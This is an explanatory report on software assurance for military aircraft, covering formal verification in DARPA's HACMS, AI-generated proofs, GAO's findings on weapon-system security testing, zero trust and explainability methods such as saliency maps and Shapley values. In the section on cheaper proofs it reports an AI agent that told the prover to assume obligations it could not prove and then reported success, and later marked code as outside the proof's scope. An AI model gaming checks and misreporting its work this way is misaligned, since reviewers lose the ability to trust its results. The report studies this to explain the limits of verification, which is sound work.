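The engineers then rebuilt much of the software. They wrote a model of each aircraft that listed the software components and the connections between them. For each component, they stated assumptions about its inputs and what it had to guarantee if those assumptions held. A tool checked whether these guarantees together implied the properties they wanted for the whole aircraft. One such property was that the helicopter could accept a navigation command only while the ground station had the right level of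 authority.

They rewrote critical components in Ivory, a restricted language that prevents memory errors and most undefined behaviour. The mission computers ran seL4, and another tool generated the code that connected the components. On the quadcopter, the camera software still ran on ordinary Linux, inside a virtual machine so that seL4 could confine it.

DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study on the agency's website, says the team rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code "with formal methods". After similar work on the Little Bird helicopter, the red team had six weeks to break in and failed. DARPA then gave the red team access to the partition that ran the camera. The team could not get out of that partition or disrupt anything else, and it failed again while the helicopter was flying with two test pilots on board.

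### How far the results support DARPA's claims

Cofer and colleagues confirm that their red team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. The team had the design documents, source code and compiled programs, which is more than most real attackers would have. Cofer and colleagues worked on the project themselves, but they describe its gaps in some detail.

DARPA compares the certainty of such software with that of a mathematical theorem. The comparison fits seL4 much better than it fits most of the 80,000 lines. Ivory can guarantee that a flight-control routine never writes outside its memory, but not that it steers correctly. The proofs about the whole aircraft also relied on guarantees about individual components, which engineers could support with tests instead of proofs.

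Other parts had no proof. The hardware of Little Bird's flight-control computer required VxWorks, a commercial operating system that nobody had formally verified. The team accepted this because the mission computer stood between VxWorks and the outside world. Most of the tool that generated the connecting code was also unverified.

The flight tests were narrower than DARPA's account suggests. Cofer and colleagues describe two prepared attacks on the helicopter, both of which failed. In one, a rigged device in a USB socket was meant to spread malicious code from the data-logging software and disable the camera. In the other, tampered camera software was meant to change the waypoints and send the aircraft into simulated forbidden airspace. DARPA wrote that its team was confident enough to risk the pilots' lives, but a safety pilot could switch off the autonomous functions at any time.

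DARPA's statement that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera partition is reasonable if seL4's assumptions held and the engineers had configured it correctly. The red team was more cautious in its final report, which described the aircraft as "resilient against most forms of attack", to a degree rarely seen even in systems already in service.

The engineers excluded some attacks from the start. They assumed that an authorised user may give any order, including one that destroys the aircraft, and that anyone can jam a radio. An attacker who had taken over the ground station could therefore still have commanded the helicopter. The team drew many of its requirements from public catalogues of known attacks and weaknesses, so Böhme's argument about requirements nobody has thought of applies here too.

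The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that the changes worked as a whole. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from mathematical proof, because the team also added authentication, moved to a safer programming language and separated components that used to share everything. Encrypting the quadcopter's radio link would have stopped one of the original attacks without any proof.

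### PROVERS and unmodified software

DARPA has continued this work in a later programme, PROVERS. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes an early trial at Collins Aerospace. The team ran existing, unmodified software that plans missions for several uncrewed aircraft in a Linux virtual machine on seL4. The software completed a surveillance mission in a hardware-in-the-loop simulation, which connects real computing hardware to a simulated aircraft. seL4's support for multiple processor cores was unfinished, so two of the applications had to run in the simulator instead.

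Running the mission software in a virtual machine is far cheaper than rewriting it, but protects less. The virtual machine has a single interface to the outside, which leaves attackers few ways in or out. The mission software inside keeps whatever flaws it had before. Its job is to send out guidance such as airspeed and bank angle, so an attacker who took it over could send bad guidance through the permitted interface. Cofer lists a firewall and a behaviour monitor among the planned additions, and these could catch some of the bad guidance.

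### Proofs of the wrong specification

A program can be wrong even when a tool has accepted every step of its proof. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives several examples from a project at the German security company secunet. AI agents wrote nearly all of the project's roughly 78,000 lines of cryptography and communication software in SPARK. The prover verified all 49,280 proof obligations.

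One component was for SSH, a protocol for secure remote connections. Both sides compute encryption keys from a shared secret $K$, a value $H$ that summarises their opening exchange, a letter $X$ and a session identifier. The standard requires the first formula below, and the agent wrote the second:

$$\text{HASH}(K \,\|\, H \,\|\, X \,\|\, \mathit{id}) \qquad\qquad \text{HASH}(K \,\|\, X \,\|\, H \,\|\, \mathit{id})$$

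The proofs covered run-time errors, such as reading outside a list. Swapping two fields causes no such error, and nobody had specified their order. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation, worked because it did not use these keys, but the first encrypted packet failed.

Two copies of the agent's program would probably have communicated successfully, since both would have made the same mistake. The test revealed the mistake because other people had written OpenSSH. A contractor that builds both ends of a military radio link may have no independent program to test against. The agent's mistake was also easy to notice because it stopped communication. A missing rule about who may send commands might have no visible effect until somebody exploited it.

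In another component, the agent had written an encoding routine that always packed two bits into each number, which was correct only for the smallest version of the algorithm. The proofs succeeded, and the code passed the official tests for that version. Only the tests for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

Proof is still useful despite these failures. The SPARK proofs excluded whole classes of memory and arithmetic errors, and checks that took less effort caught other mistakes. Philipp attributes the collection's reliability to the combination of proofs, standard test cases, trials against other programs and human review.

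### Unproved code and the trusted base

A proof also doesn't cover code that nobody has tried to prove. A test from April 2026 shows where flaws can remain. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a version of the common compression library zlib, in the Lean language and proved important properties of it. One theorem is that decompression reverses compression for any data $d$ smaller than a gigabyte:

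$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d)) = d$$

A "compressor" that returns its input unchanged would satisfy this theorem. The theorem also doesn't cover malicious files made without the compressor. Other proofs covered the compression format and checksums.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes having a Claude agent attack the library without telling it about the proofs. Sixteen fuzzers ran more than 105 million tests in about 19 hours. They found no memory errors in the proved code but found two flaws elsewhere.

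The first flaw was in the parser that reads ZIP archives, for which nobody had written theorems. An archive's header gives the size of the compressed data, and the parser used that number without checking it against the file. A 156-byte archive whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The other flaw was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need in order to run. To store an array of $n$ bytes, the runtime reserved $24+n$ bytes of memory. For the largest 64-bit value of $n$, that sum is too big for the computer's 64 bits and wraps around:

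$$24 + (2^{64}-1) \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}$$

The program therefore reserved 23 bytes and could then write far more data than would fit. The flaw was in every version of Lean 4 up to that date and affected even programs whose own code was correct.

The runtime, and usually the compiler, are part of the trusted base, which is everything a proof assumes to be correct but does not cover. Philipp's proofs cover the source code, which an unverified compiler turned into machine code. The seL4 proof covers the compiled program, so it does not assume that the compiler is correct, but it still depends on the processor.

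Solvers can be wrong. Anyone can check a counterexample that a solver finds, but when a solver reports that none exists, there is nothing to check. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports defects in five solvers, including the widely used z3. Some of the solvers reported that a problem had no solution when it had one, which could make a false proof look valid.

His remedy is to make the solver produce a detailed certificate for each answer, which a much smaller program then checks. AI agents wrote the checkers and proved them correct. The solvers no longer have to be trusted, but the proof assistant, several compilers and the human review of specifications still do. The checkers stopped every attack in his tests, but the tools meant to keep the agents from altering specifications and checks had six gaps, which he then fixed.

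Assumptions about hardware are harder to remove. A proof about the seL4 kernel is useful only if the machine starts the version that engineers verified. Many chips have a root of trust, a component that checks software before it runs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a flaw in one such component, Caliptra, that could have let it run unchecked firmware. An attacker who exploited a flaw like this might replace a verified program without finding a mistake in it.

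### How AI has made proofs cheaper

The main objection to formal verification has been its cost, but that is changing quickly. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language whose solver completes much of the proof automatically, but on only 27% in Lean. On a related test in which models only had to verify Dafny programs, success rates rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. Many of the tasks asked for a single function, and a few specifications had loopholes that allowed trivial answers.

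Philipp's SPARK project gives a rough idea of how much human time AI agents can save. A junior developer had needed about six weeks to implement and verify one encryption scheme. With AI agents, a comparable job took about six hours of human supervision. Philipp estimates that the agents cut human time by a factor of 20 to 40, but he calls the single comparison illustrative only. The proofs for both versions were of the weaker kind, which rule out run-time errors but don't show that the scheme computes the right result.

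The largest results come from Anthropic and the verification company Theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for fuzzing open-source software, so they had already been through a lot of automated testing. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs total 180 million lines.

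Claude turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests into specifications requiring that no input up to a certain size cause a crash. It then wrote proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a program can call a library, and Rocq checked them. The proofs average about 750,000 lines per entry point. People won't read proofs that long, and don't need to if the checker is sound and the specification is right.

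The work also uncovered flaws that years of testing had missed. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") mentions one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and over two gigabytes of memory. A valid proof limited to smaller inputs would not have revealed it.

The guarantees are much narrower than seL4's. *ProofStudio* (Nagashima, 2026) describes them as proofs that the code does not crash, under explicit assumptions about how it runs. A library can meet that standard and still return wrong answers or leak secrets. RBC-Ukraine adds that the proofs cover single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors in a simplified model of Linux. The HACMS aircraft used ARM and PowerPC chips, among others. The same libraries compiled for those chips would need new proofs, though AI might now produce them cheaply.

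### What cheaper proofs leave unsolved

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that language models are particularly well suited to writing proofs. It doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because a proof checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again. This argument is strong as long as the model can't change the claim being checked.

Philipp's agent got around that condition by telling the prover to assume some obligations that the agent could not prove, then reporting success. A human reviewer noticed. After Philipp forbade this, the agent instead marked sections of code as outside the scope of the proof. He could not ban that outright, because some code, such as the routines that handle network connections, has to be outside the proof. Someone therefore still has to check what the proof covers, even if nobody checks the proof itself.

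Writing the specification is also still difficult. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that someone must define how an application should behave before an AI system can verify it. Nagashima's example is a program that sorts a list. A specification that requires only that the output be in order would accept a program that always returns an empty list. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

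Anthropic's later experiments suggest how much the specification matters. According to Help Net Security, researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 old versions of software with 21 known logic bugs, which are violations of a rule the program should follow. In one method, the model wrote an informal argument that the code was correct and looked for places where the argument failed. It found eight of the bugs when it had to work out the rules from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rules.

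That comparison slightly overstates the model's ability, because telling it which rule a program breaks also hints at where to look. In practice, engineers would have to write down many rules without knowing which ones their program violates. Some models could also recall older bugs in the set from their training. Still, the gap between eight and 21 suggests that a capable model can do much more with a rule than without one.

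### Isolation on the surveillance aircraft

For the surveillance aircraft, the most useful proof would show that parts of its software are isolated from each other. Its mission computer could run seL4 and keep the camera and classifier in one partition, and the software that checks commands and sends waypoints in another. The classifier's partition would have a single outgoing channel, for short reports with a position and a score. An attacker who exploited the picture-handling code would then control the camera but could not write waypoints to the flight-control computer. This would close the route through the shared cable, as long as the engineers set up the permissions correctly and the proof's assumptions hold.

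The attacker could still send false reports. The kernel would allow them because the classifier's partition has permission to use the channel. A parser could reject a report in the wrong format or a score above 1, but it would accept "no vehicle, score 0.1" even if there were a truck on the road.

An opponent with netting can cause the same false report without breaking into the aircraft. HACMS didn't test for this. The quadcopter's camera software drew boxes around objects of a chosen colour. The engineers treated this software as untrusted and asked whether an attacker could escape from its partition, not whether it drew the boxes in the right places.

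To prove that the reports are true, engineers would need a specification of what a truck looks like in a photograph, which nobody knows how to write. Researchers can prove some narrower properties of neural networks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that instead proves cryptographically that a particular language model wrote a particular reply. A similar system for images could show that nobody had swapped the aircraft's classifier for another, but the original classifier could still be wrong.

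False reports can also affect where the aircraft flies. If a later version followed any vehicle it found, its route planner would use the classifier's reports to choose the next waypoint. An opponent could then lead the aircraft away from the road by towing a plywood truck on a trailer, even though every message on board passed through a channel the designers had approved.

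## What have security tests of military systems found, and why do flaws stay unfixed?

The red team in DARPA's HACMS trial found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt parts of two aircraft. Ordinary weapon programmes did much worse. GAO reported in 2018 that, between 2012 and 2017, military testers found mission-critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the major American weapon systems they attacked in the later stages of development. These are flaws that could keep a system from doing its job. The review is old, but it is a useful baseline because it describes what the testers did, how operators reacted and whether anyone had fixed the flaws that earlier tests found.

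### How testers got in

GAO's auditors read test reports for selected systems and interviewed staff from every military test organisation, the National Security Agency (NSA) and nine large programmes. Testers checked whether a system kept attackers out, whether its operators noticed an attack, and whether they could respond and recover.

One two-person team got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A Pentagon test official objected that such times are a poor measure of security, because an adversary who can spend months on a system doesn't care whether a password takes hours or days to break. That is a fair objection to measuring security by time, but a password that can be guessed in nine seconds is still weak.

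Several systems contained commercial or open-source software whose default passwords nobody had changed, so the testers looked them up on the internet. In another system, the designers had limited what each user could do but left the internal messages unencrypted. An ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password in those messages and log in as the administrator.

Some systems were fragile as well as open to attack. Attackers usually begin by scanning a system, sending probes to see what responds. In some tests, a simple scan shut down parts of the system, and one team had to stop for safety reasons.

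Once inside, one team watched the operators' screens live and could manipulate the system. Another displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. A third downloaded 100 gigabytes of data.

Operators often didn't notice the testers. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it deliberately made its activity easy to detect. When a team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators didn't suspect one because the system often crashed for no clear reason. In another test, the intrusion alarm correctly detected the testers, but the operators had learned to ignore it because it was always red.

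One system did better. It kept out remote attackers, but it failed against authorised users and people who could physically reach it, such as visitors touring a ship.

### What the tests could not show

GAO kept the systems anonymous for security reasons and published no rates for different kinds of flaw, so readers can't tell how many systems had default passwords. Each example comes from a single system, and the most memorable ones may not be typical. The programmes were still in development, so engineers may have fixed some flaws before troops received the equipment. Every system was American, so the results don't show whether other countries' weapons are more or less secure.

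Other limits on the tests make the systems look more secure than they are. Most tests lasted a few days to a few weeks, and outside events cut one to 41 hours. With so little time, testers took the easiest way in and did not look for others. They mostly imitated attackers of low to moderate skill. They generally did not test industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as a ship's engines and fire suppression. One system used its contractor's corporate network, which the testers did not have permission to attack.

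GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably knew about only a fraction of the flaws. This follows from how the tests worked, though nobody can calculate the fraction.

### Officials who discounted the results

Many programme officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a security test. They cited the security controls they had installed as evidence. But attackers can bypass even a working control, as testers did in the system with unencrypted internal messages, where they got around the limits on what each user could do.

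Other officials had seen test results but considered them unrealistic, because the testers had more information and access than an enemy would. The test organisations and the NSA disagreed, arguing that a real adversary can spend years gathering the same information, and that giving it to testers helps a short test imitate a long attack. This is a convincing argument that the flaws are real, but it doesn't show how long an outsider would need to find them.

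The most telling result is that some flaws stayed unfixed after they were known. One team found that a programme had corrected only one of the 20 vulnerabilities identified in an earlier assessment, and the team used those same vulnerabilities to take control of the system. Officials said they had identified a solution, but it had not been implemented, and they blamed a contractor's error. Another team exploited 10 known vulnerabilities in a different system. The impossibility of testing every input does not explain these cases, because testers had already found the flaws.

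### Contracts without security requirements

Until around 2014, many programmes began without any high-level security requirement. The Pentagon's main requirements policy didn't require security to be one of a weapon's "key performance parameters", the mandatory capabilities it is later reviewed against. Some programme offices then tried to avoid security tests, arguing that they had no security requirements to be tested against. The studies that compared possible designs also left out security, so the Pentagon could unknowingly choose a design that was harder to defend.

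GAO examined the problem again in 2021, reviewing five programmes. Three of the five contracts contained no cybersecurity requirements when the government awarded them, and in some cases officials added vague ones later. Contractors only have to deliver what the contract specifies, and the department's own guidance says "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it."

A useful requirement also needs a test and a condition for rejecting the product. For the surveillance aircraft, "communications shall be secure" would be close to worthless. A better clause would require the aircraft to ignore any command without a valid signature from the ground station. It would also specify that government testers will send forged and altered commands, and that the government will refuse delivery if the aircraft obeys one.

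Five contracts are too few to estimate how common the problem was. GAO also found progress, including more security testing during development than in earlier programmes. But at the time only the Air Force had service-wide guidance on writing such contracts. The Army published its own in March 2022. In May 2026, Navy officials said they expected to finish guidance for the Navy and the Marine Corps by the end of fiscal 2028, about seven and a half years after GAO recommended it.

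These gaps involved encryption and default passwords, which everyone in the field already knew about. Böhme describes a different problem, missing requirements that nobody had thought of, such as requiring that a processor's discarded work leave no trace.

### What suppliers gain from evidence

A contractor who runs an extra security test pays for it and may find a flaw that delays delivery. If the contractor is paid for delivery and the contract doesn't mention the test, the contractor has little reason to run it. If a flaw is missed, the people who use the weapon face the consequences years later.

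The National Academies' 2025 report on defence software has incentives as one of its three themes, alongside agility and assurance. Its general advice includes using "automatically verified evidence, when possible, not manually vetted documents", which bears directly on suppliers. A contractor can write a long document about its careful coding practices even if its code is bad. A tool that checks every new version for memory errors is harder to satisfy, and the buyer can run it again.

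The contracts GAO examined fit this explanation, but they don't show how much of the problem incentives cause. At least one senior officer, Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, wants to change the terms. He directs the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, and commands the Pentagon's cyber defence force. In GovCIO Media's *DISA Chief Signals New Approach to Industry Accountability*, he said the agency's new approach to suppliers would "absolutely" need new contract language and that he didn't expect it to be easy.

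### Why a fix takes so long to reach a weapon

Even when a contractor repairs a flaw quickly, the repair may be slow to enter service. Officials in one programme told GAO in 2018 that they were supposed to install security updates within 21 days of release, but that fully testing one could take months. An update to a missile or an aircraft needs more careful testing than an update to an email system, because a faulty one could kill people. Some deployed systems can also receive updates only when they return to particular places.

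Physical equipment adds further delay. UA.News' *Pentagon names 2030 as target for cyber protection of weapons*, which summarises a Defense News report, cites Patrick Thompson of the US Coast Guard as saying that certifying gun systems takes 15 years and that some hardware changes require workers to open the ship's hull. Even if only large changes require a gun to be certified again, engineers have a strong reason to leave a working one alone. At a March 2026 hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee, one speaker said that developers can write and deploy software in minutes, hours or days, but that buying, certifying and fielding it takes much longer.

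The effect of slow repairs is easy to estimate. If $\lambda$ is the number of fixes released per month and $W$ is the number of months each one waits before it reaches the weapon, then in the long run the average number waiting is

$$L=\lambda W$$

If the software in the surveillance aircraft needs two security fixes a month and each takes four months to test and install, the aircraft will at any time have about eight known vulnerabilities whose fixes exist but are not yet installed. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw is, so they can start working out how to exploit all eight.

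Much shorter delays have harmed civilian companies. GAO gives the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company. A fix for a flaw in one of its web applications came out in March 2017, but Equifax had not installed it by mid-May, when attackers used the flaw to reach personal data on more than 145 million people.

### Deferred maintenance and new connections

Some delays have no safety reason. On 10 September 2026, Stanton told a conference in Washington that over three decades the military had "postponed and deferred" the upkeep of its networks and data in a way it would never accept for a tank or a ship. His example, reported in MeriTalk's *Stanton Calls for Weapon-System Mindset to Improve Cyber Readiness*, was failing to upgrade an operating system when a newer version comes out.

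Flaws stay unfixed partly because of money. Raw Story's *Top cyber general warns of Pentagon 'peril' as tech vulnerability spikes* (2026), relaying a Washington Post report, says Stanton stated that the department had neglected network maintenance to fund advanced weapons. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations made a similar criticism. The article also mentions a 2025 GAO review of 24 Pentagon IT programmes, two of which had no cybersecurity risk strategy. Stanton and the GAO review were mainly concerned with networks and office systems, so they are only indirect evidence about the software inside weapons. But weapons connect to those networks, and GAO warned in 2018 that an insecure older system can endanger a newer one that depends on it.

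Connecting old equipment to a network also makes it more exposed to attack. Engineers left security controls out of many industrial control systems because they designed them for places where everyone with access could be trusted. That was reasonable for a pump controller in a locked engine room, but it becomes a risk when the navy links the controller to the ship's network so that officers can check the pump from the bridge. UA.News reports that militaries are increasingly connecting formerly isolated equipment in this way.

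Pentagon officials told GAO that programme offices might not know which control systems were inside their own weapons. Several programme officials thought weapons were safer than other computers because weapons had no direct internet connection, but these officials overlooked entry points such as radio and radar receivers.

### Which of these causes are avoidable

Most of the flaws the testers exploited could have been avoided without any advance in testing or proof. Changing a default password takes minutes, encryption for internal messages has existed for decades, and one programme could have fixed the 19 flaws it left open just by installing the solution.

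Slow updates result partly from the limits of software and partly from design choices. Testers need months because a change to one component can affect others, and nobody can test every combination of behaviours to rule that out. But designers decide how much a change can affect. If a verified kernel keeps the aircraft's camera software apart from its flight controls, engineers can update the camera software with fewer tests of everything else. If every component can reach every other, they have to assume the change could have affected any of them. Designers make that choice early in a programme, and GAO found that adding security late is harder and more expensive.

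Removing the avoidable flaws would make a weapon much harder to attack, since the test teams in GAO's review seldom had to try anything difficult. It would not make the weapon secure, because attackers could still look for flaws like the one in FFmpeg, which nobody noticed for years.

### What General Stanton counted

Stanton also said in his September speech that zero-day vulnerabilities had multiplied "by a factor of ten", according to DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (2026). A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix for it. In the remarks that DefenseScoop quoted, he gave no starting date, no source for the figure and no list of systems.

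A week later, Raw Story reported a tenfold rise in vulnerabilities across the Pentagon's own ageing networks. The quoted remarks don't support that version, because Stanton spoke about zero-days in general.

He was probably describing how fast people now find flaws. AI tools have greatly sped up the search, and GovCIO Media quotes him on companies that use them to find vulnerabilities. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD already existed in 2010, before anyone had found it, so a tenfold rise in discoveries doesn't mean that the software has become ten times worse. The danger still grows, because attackers can use the same tools and each discovery adds work for the people who install fixes.

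With ten times as many fixes and the same four-month delay, the formula for waiting fixes gives about 80 known vulnerabilities on the surveillance aircraft instead of eight. To get back to eight, its engineers would have to cut the delay to about 12 days. They could test many fixes together, so the work would not have to grow tenfold, but each fix would still wait four months unless testing became faster. In June, Stanton said that his team could not find, repair and patch flaws across the whole network fast enough, and SIGNAL Media's *DISA Director Calls for Industry Partnerships as Frontier AI Reshapes Warfighting* reports that he asked industry for help.

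Stanton also said in September that defenders used to concentrate on critical vulnerabilities, but attackers can now use AI to link several minor ones into a serious attack. GAO described such chaining in 2018, when it took more skill. A programme that fixes only its worst-rated flaws is therefore taking a bigger risk than it used to.

He doesn't think AI agents should repair everything on their own. He described an infantryman under fire whose radio depends on the network. An agent that changes a setting nobody understands could cut that soldier off. The programme officials who spent months testing updates had the same worry, and faster tools for finding flaws do not remove it.

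### Fewer testers and fewer public reports

It has become harder to learn whether military systems have improved since 2018. After Hegseth's cuts, DOT&E has far fewer staff and oversees fewer programmes. The armed services' own testers can still attack weapons in tests, but fewer people outside those services now check how well they do it.

On 30 July 2026 the office's director, Amy Henninger, also withdrew 25 years of its unclassified annual reports from public view, according to *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. Readers now need a military access card, which requires an FBI background check. The Pentagon said it did this because adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", and that its defence partners still had access.

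Critics disputed that restricting the reports was necessary or legal. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that hiding reports of malfunctioning weapons could lead to service members' deaths. She also recalled that Henninger had promised at her 2025 nomination hearing to keep the public informed as far as possible. Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that the 1983 law that created the office requires unclassified annual reports without restrictions on who may read them, and that a 2011 law requires the department to post such reports online.

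The Pentagon's argument has some merit. GAO left out the names of weapons because details could help an attacker, and a language model can search 25 years of reports much faster than an analyst can. But most of these reports had been public for years, so any government that wanted them has had time to copy them, and the withdrawal protects future reports better than past ones. It also removes much more than cybersecurity findings, since the reports described ordinary problems with performance and maintenance. Officials also took the reports offline briefly after the attacks of September 2001, but they gave printed copies to news organisations.

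In 2018, GAO supported its main finding with the test office's 2017 annual report, which stated that tests consistently found mission-critical vulnerabilities. The public can no longer check on the Pentagon's website whether later reports stated the same. Earlier in 2026, defence officials also blocked the release of GAO's annual report on the F-35 fighter, for the first time in more than 20 years.

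### Zero trust

The Pentagon's main plan for limiting the damage from flaws it hasn't found or fixed is called zero trust. On older networks, anyone who gets past the outer defenses can reach most of the systems inside. Zero trust controls access to each system separately. *Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton on Network Warfare Shift, Zero Trust* (Edwards, 2026) describes continuous checks on every user and device, which Stanton sums up as "never trust, always verify".

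With zero trust, each waypoint sent over the surveillance aircraft's shared cable would carry a cryptographic signature. The flight-control computer would check who sent it, whether that sender may set waypoints, and perhaps whether the waypoint lies inside the patrol area. An attacker who took over only the camera software could still send waypoints over the cable, but the flight-control computer would reject them.

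Zero trust would have made several of the attacks in GAO's review harder. It gives less protection against an attacker who has taken over the ground station, though strict permissions can limit what that attacker's commands do. Its checks are also software and may have flaws.

The checks can also fail if jamming cuts an aircraft off from the service that confirms identities. Its designers must decide in advance whether it should then obey or ignore commands it can't verify. Randy Resnick, who directed the Pentagon's zero-trust office, accepted that zero trust might not suit every weapon. Executive Gov reports that he thought bringing it to tanks, aircraft and ships could take ten years or more, even though Congress has mandated it for weapon systems.

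The dates in public reports are easy to confuse. The department has a deadline of fiscal 2027 to reach its basic "target level" on office networks. UA.News gives 2030 as the target for beginning the work on weapons and operational technology, the military's term for equipment such as pumps, power supplies and factory machines. But slides by Resnick (2025) give fiscal 2030 as a "notional" date for reaching the target level in operational technology. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that he hoped for full implementation in operational technology by 2030, which would then inform the guidance for weapons. An opinion article in DefenseScoop quotes Resnick as suggesting fiscal 2035 "and beyond" for weapon systems.

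So 2030 is best read as a hope for the equipment around weapons and, at most, a starting date for the weapons themselves. Planning for weapons was at an early stage when Resnick spoke. In April 2025, the DoD Inspector General (2025) found that Resnick's office had not completed the zero-trust policies for weapon systems that a law for fiscal 2022 required. If Resnick's estimate for weapons is right, a ship that enters service in 2026 could sail for nine years or more before its guns and missiles have zero-trust protections.

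## How much can designers explain about a trained model?

Explainability is the degree to which people can say why a model gave an output and predict what it will do in other cases. Designers can often identify which parts of an input affected a model's output, and researchers can now describe some of the steps inside a large network. But they can rarely predict how the model will treat inputs nobody has tried.

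### Three meanings of "explanation"

Suppose the surveillance aircraft's classifier marks a farm trailer as a truck. An analyst may ask why it marked this trailer, and the answer may be that the wheels raised the score. An engineer may ask how the classifier works in general, such as how its layers combine edges into wheels and wheels into vehicles. The official who approves the aircraft needs to know what the classifier will do on future patrols, with trucks and netting that weren't in the tests.

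Assurance is confidence about future use, so it depends on the answer to the official's question. The other two kinds of explanation help only if they support a prediction.

Designers can print every parameter and intermediate result of the classifier, which in one sense gives them a full account of it. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) accept that such a printout is a true explanation but consider it neither understandable nor efficient enough to be useful. Shorter explanations leave things out. Any single decision has infinitely many possible explanations, just as infinitely many curves pass through one point. An explanation inferred from the model's behavior can match every decision so far and still be wrong about the next one. In general, the only way to find where it goes wrong is to try more inputs.

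One military example is an image-recognition system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A map of the pixels that affected the answer would help describe the mistake. The people in charge would also want to know how the training data led to the mistake, because that could suggest where else the system will make it.

### Saliency maps, LIME and surrogate models

A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that affected a model's score. The simplest kind uses the gradient. If $f(x)$ is the classifier's score for picture $x$, the map's value at pixel $j$ is

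$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}$$

This is how fast the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. The calculation is similar to the one used in training, except that it varies the pixels and keeps the parameters fixed.

Gradients can miss important pixels when the score is close to its maximum. Suppose a truck's wheels and its cab are each enough to push the score to 0.99. Dimming either one slightly changes almost nothing, so the map is dark over both. A method called integrated gradients tries to correct this. It starts from a baseline $b$, such as an all-black picture, turns it gradually into the real one, and adds up the gradients on the way:

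$$(x_j-b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

The values for all the pixels then add up to $f(x)-f(b)$, the difference between the two scores.

The tests below also involve two other methods. GradCAM uses gradients at a late layer of the network to produce a coarse map of regions. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the layers, which tends to give sharp, detailed pictures.

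LIME needs no access to the parameters. It makes many altered copies of the picture, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the scores. The weights show which parts of the picture affected the score. This sum describes the model only for pictures similar to the original.

A surrogate model imitates the whole classifier. Engineers run the classifier on thousands of pictures, record its answers and train a readable model, such as a small decision tree, to give the same answers. If the tree matches the classifier on 98 pictures out of 100, they can predict most of the classifier's behaviour by reading the tree. But the other two pictures may be the ones with netting, and the engineers couldn't tell that from the tree.

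### Shapley values and the two detectors

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff fairly among players. When they are used to explain a model, the players are parts of the input, and the payoff is the change in the model's score from a baseline. The parts are added one at a time, and a part's Shapley value is the average change in score from adding that part, taken over every possible order.

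This average leaves out how the features combine. For example, one hypothetical detector triggers only if it finds both heat and the shape of a vehicle, while another triggers if it finds either.

| Heat | Shape | AND detector | OR detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0 | 0 |
| present | absent | 0 | 1 |
| absent | present | 0 | 1 |
| present | present | 1 | 1 |

Both detectors fire at a truck with a warm engine and an uncovered body. To explain this result, take the case with both cues absent as the baseline. Write $v$ for a detector's output when only the listed cues are present. Heat arrives first in one order and second in the other, so its value is

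$$\phi_{\text{heat}}=\tfrac12\big[v(\text{heat})-v(\text{none})\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\text{heat, shape})-v(\text{shape})\big]$$

For the AND detector this is $\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=0.5$. For the OR detector it is $\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.5$. Shape also gets 0.5 in both, because the two cues are interchangeable within each detector.

The explanations are exact and identical, yet the detectors disagree whenever only one cue is missing. If the driver covers the engine with a thermal blanket, the AND detector misses the truck but the OR detector still reports it. If someone puts a heater in a field, only the OR detector reports a truck. An officer who saw only the Shapley values could not tell which trick would work.

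More information would separate the detectors. With a baseline that has heat but no shape, the AND detector gives shape a value of 1, while the OR detector gives both cues 0. Engineers can also calculate how two cues interact:

$$v(\text{heat, shape})-v(\text{heat})-v(\text{shape})+v(\text{none})$$

The result is 1 for the AND detector and −1 for the OR detector. But a picture with 1,000 patches has 499,500 pairs of patches, as well as groups of three or more.

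To find the Shapley values, the engineer had to run each detector on all four combinations. Those four results describe the detector completely, but averaging them removed the difference that the officer needed. A real picture has too many combinations to run them all, so software such as SHAP, the best-known tool based on Shapley values, estimates the average from a sample.

### Do saliency maps depend on the model?

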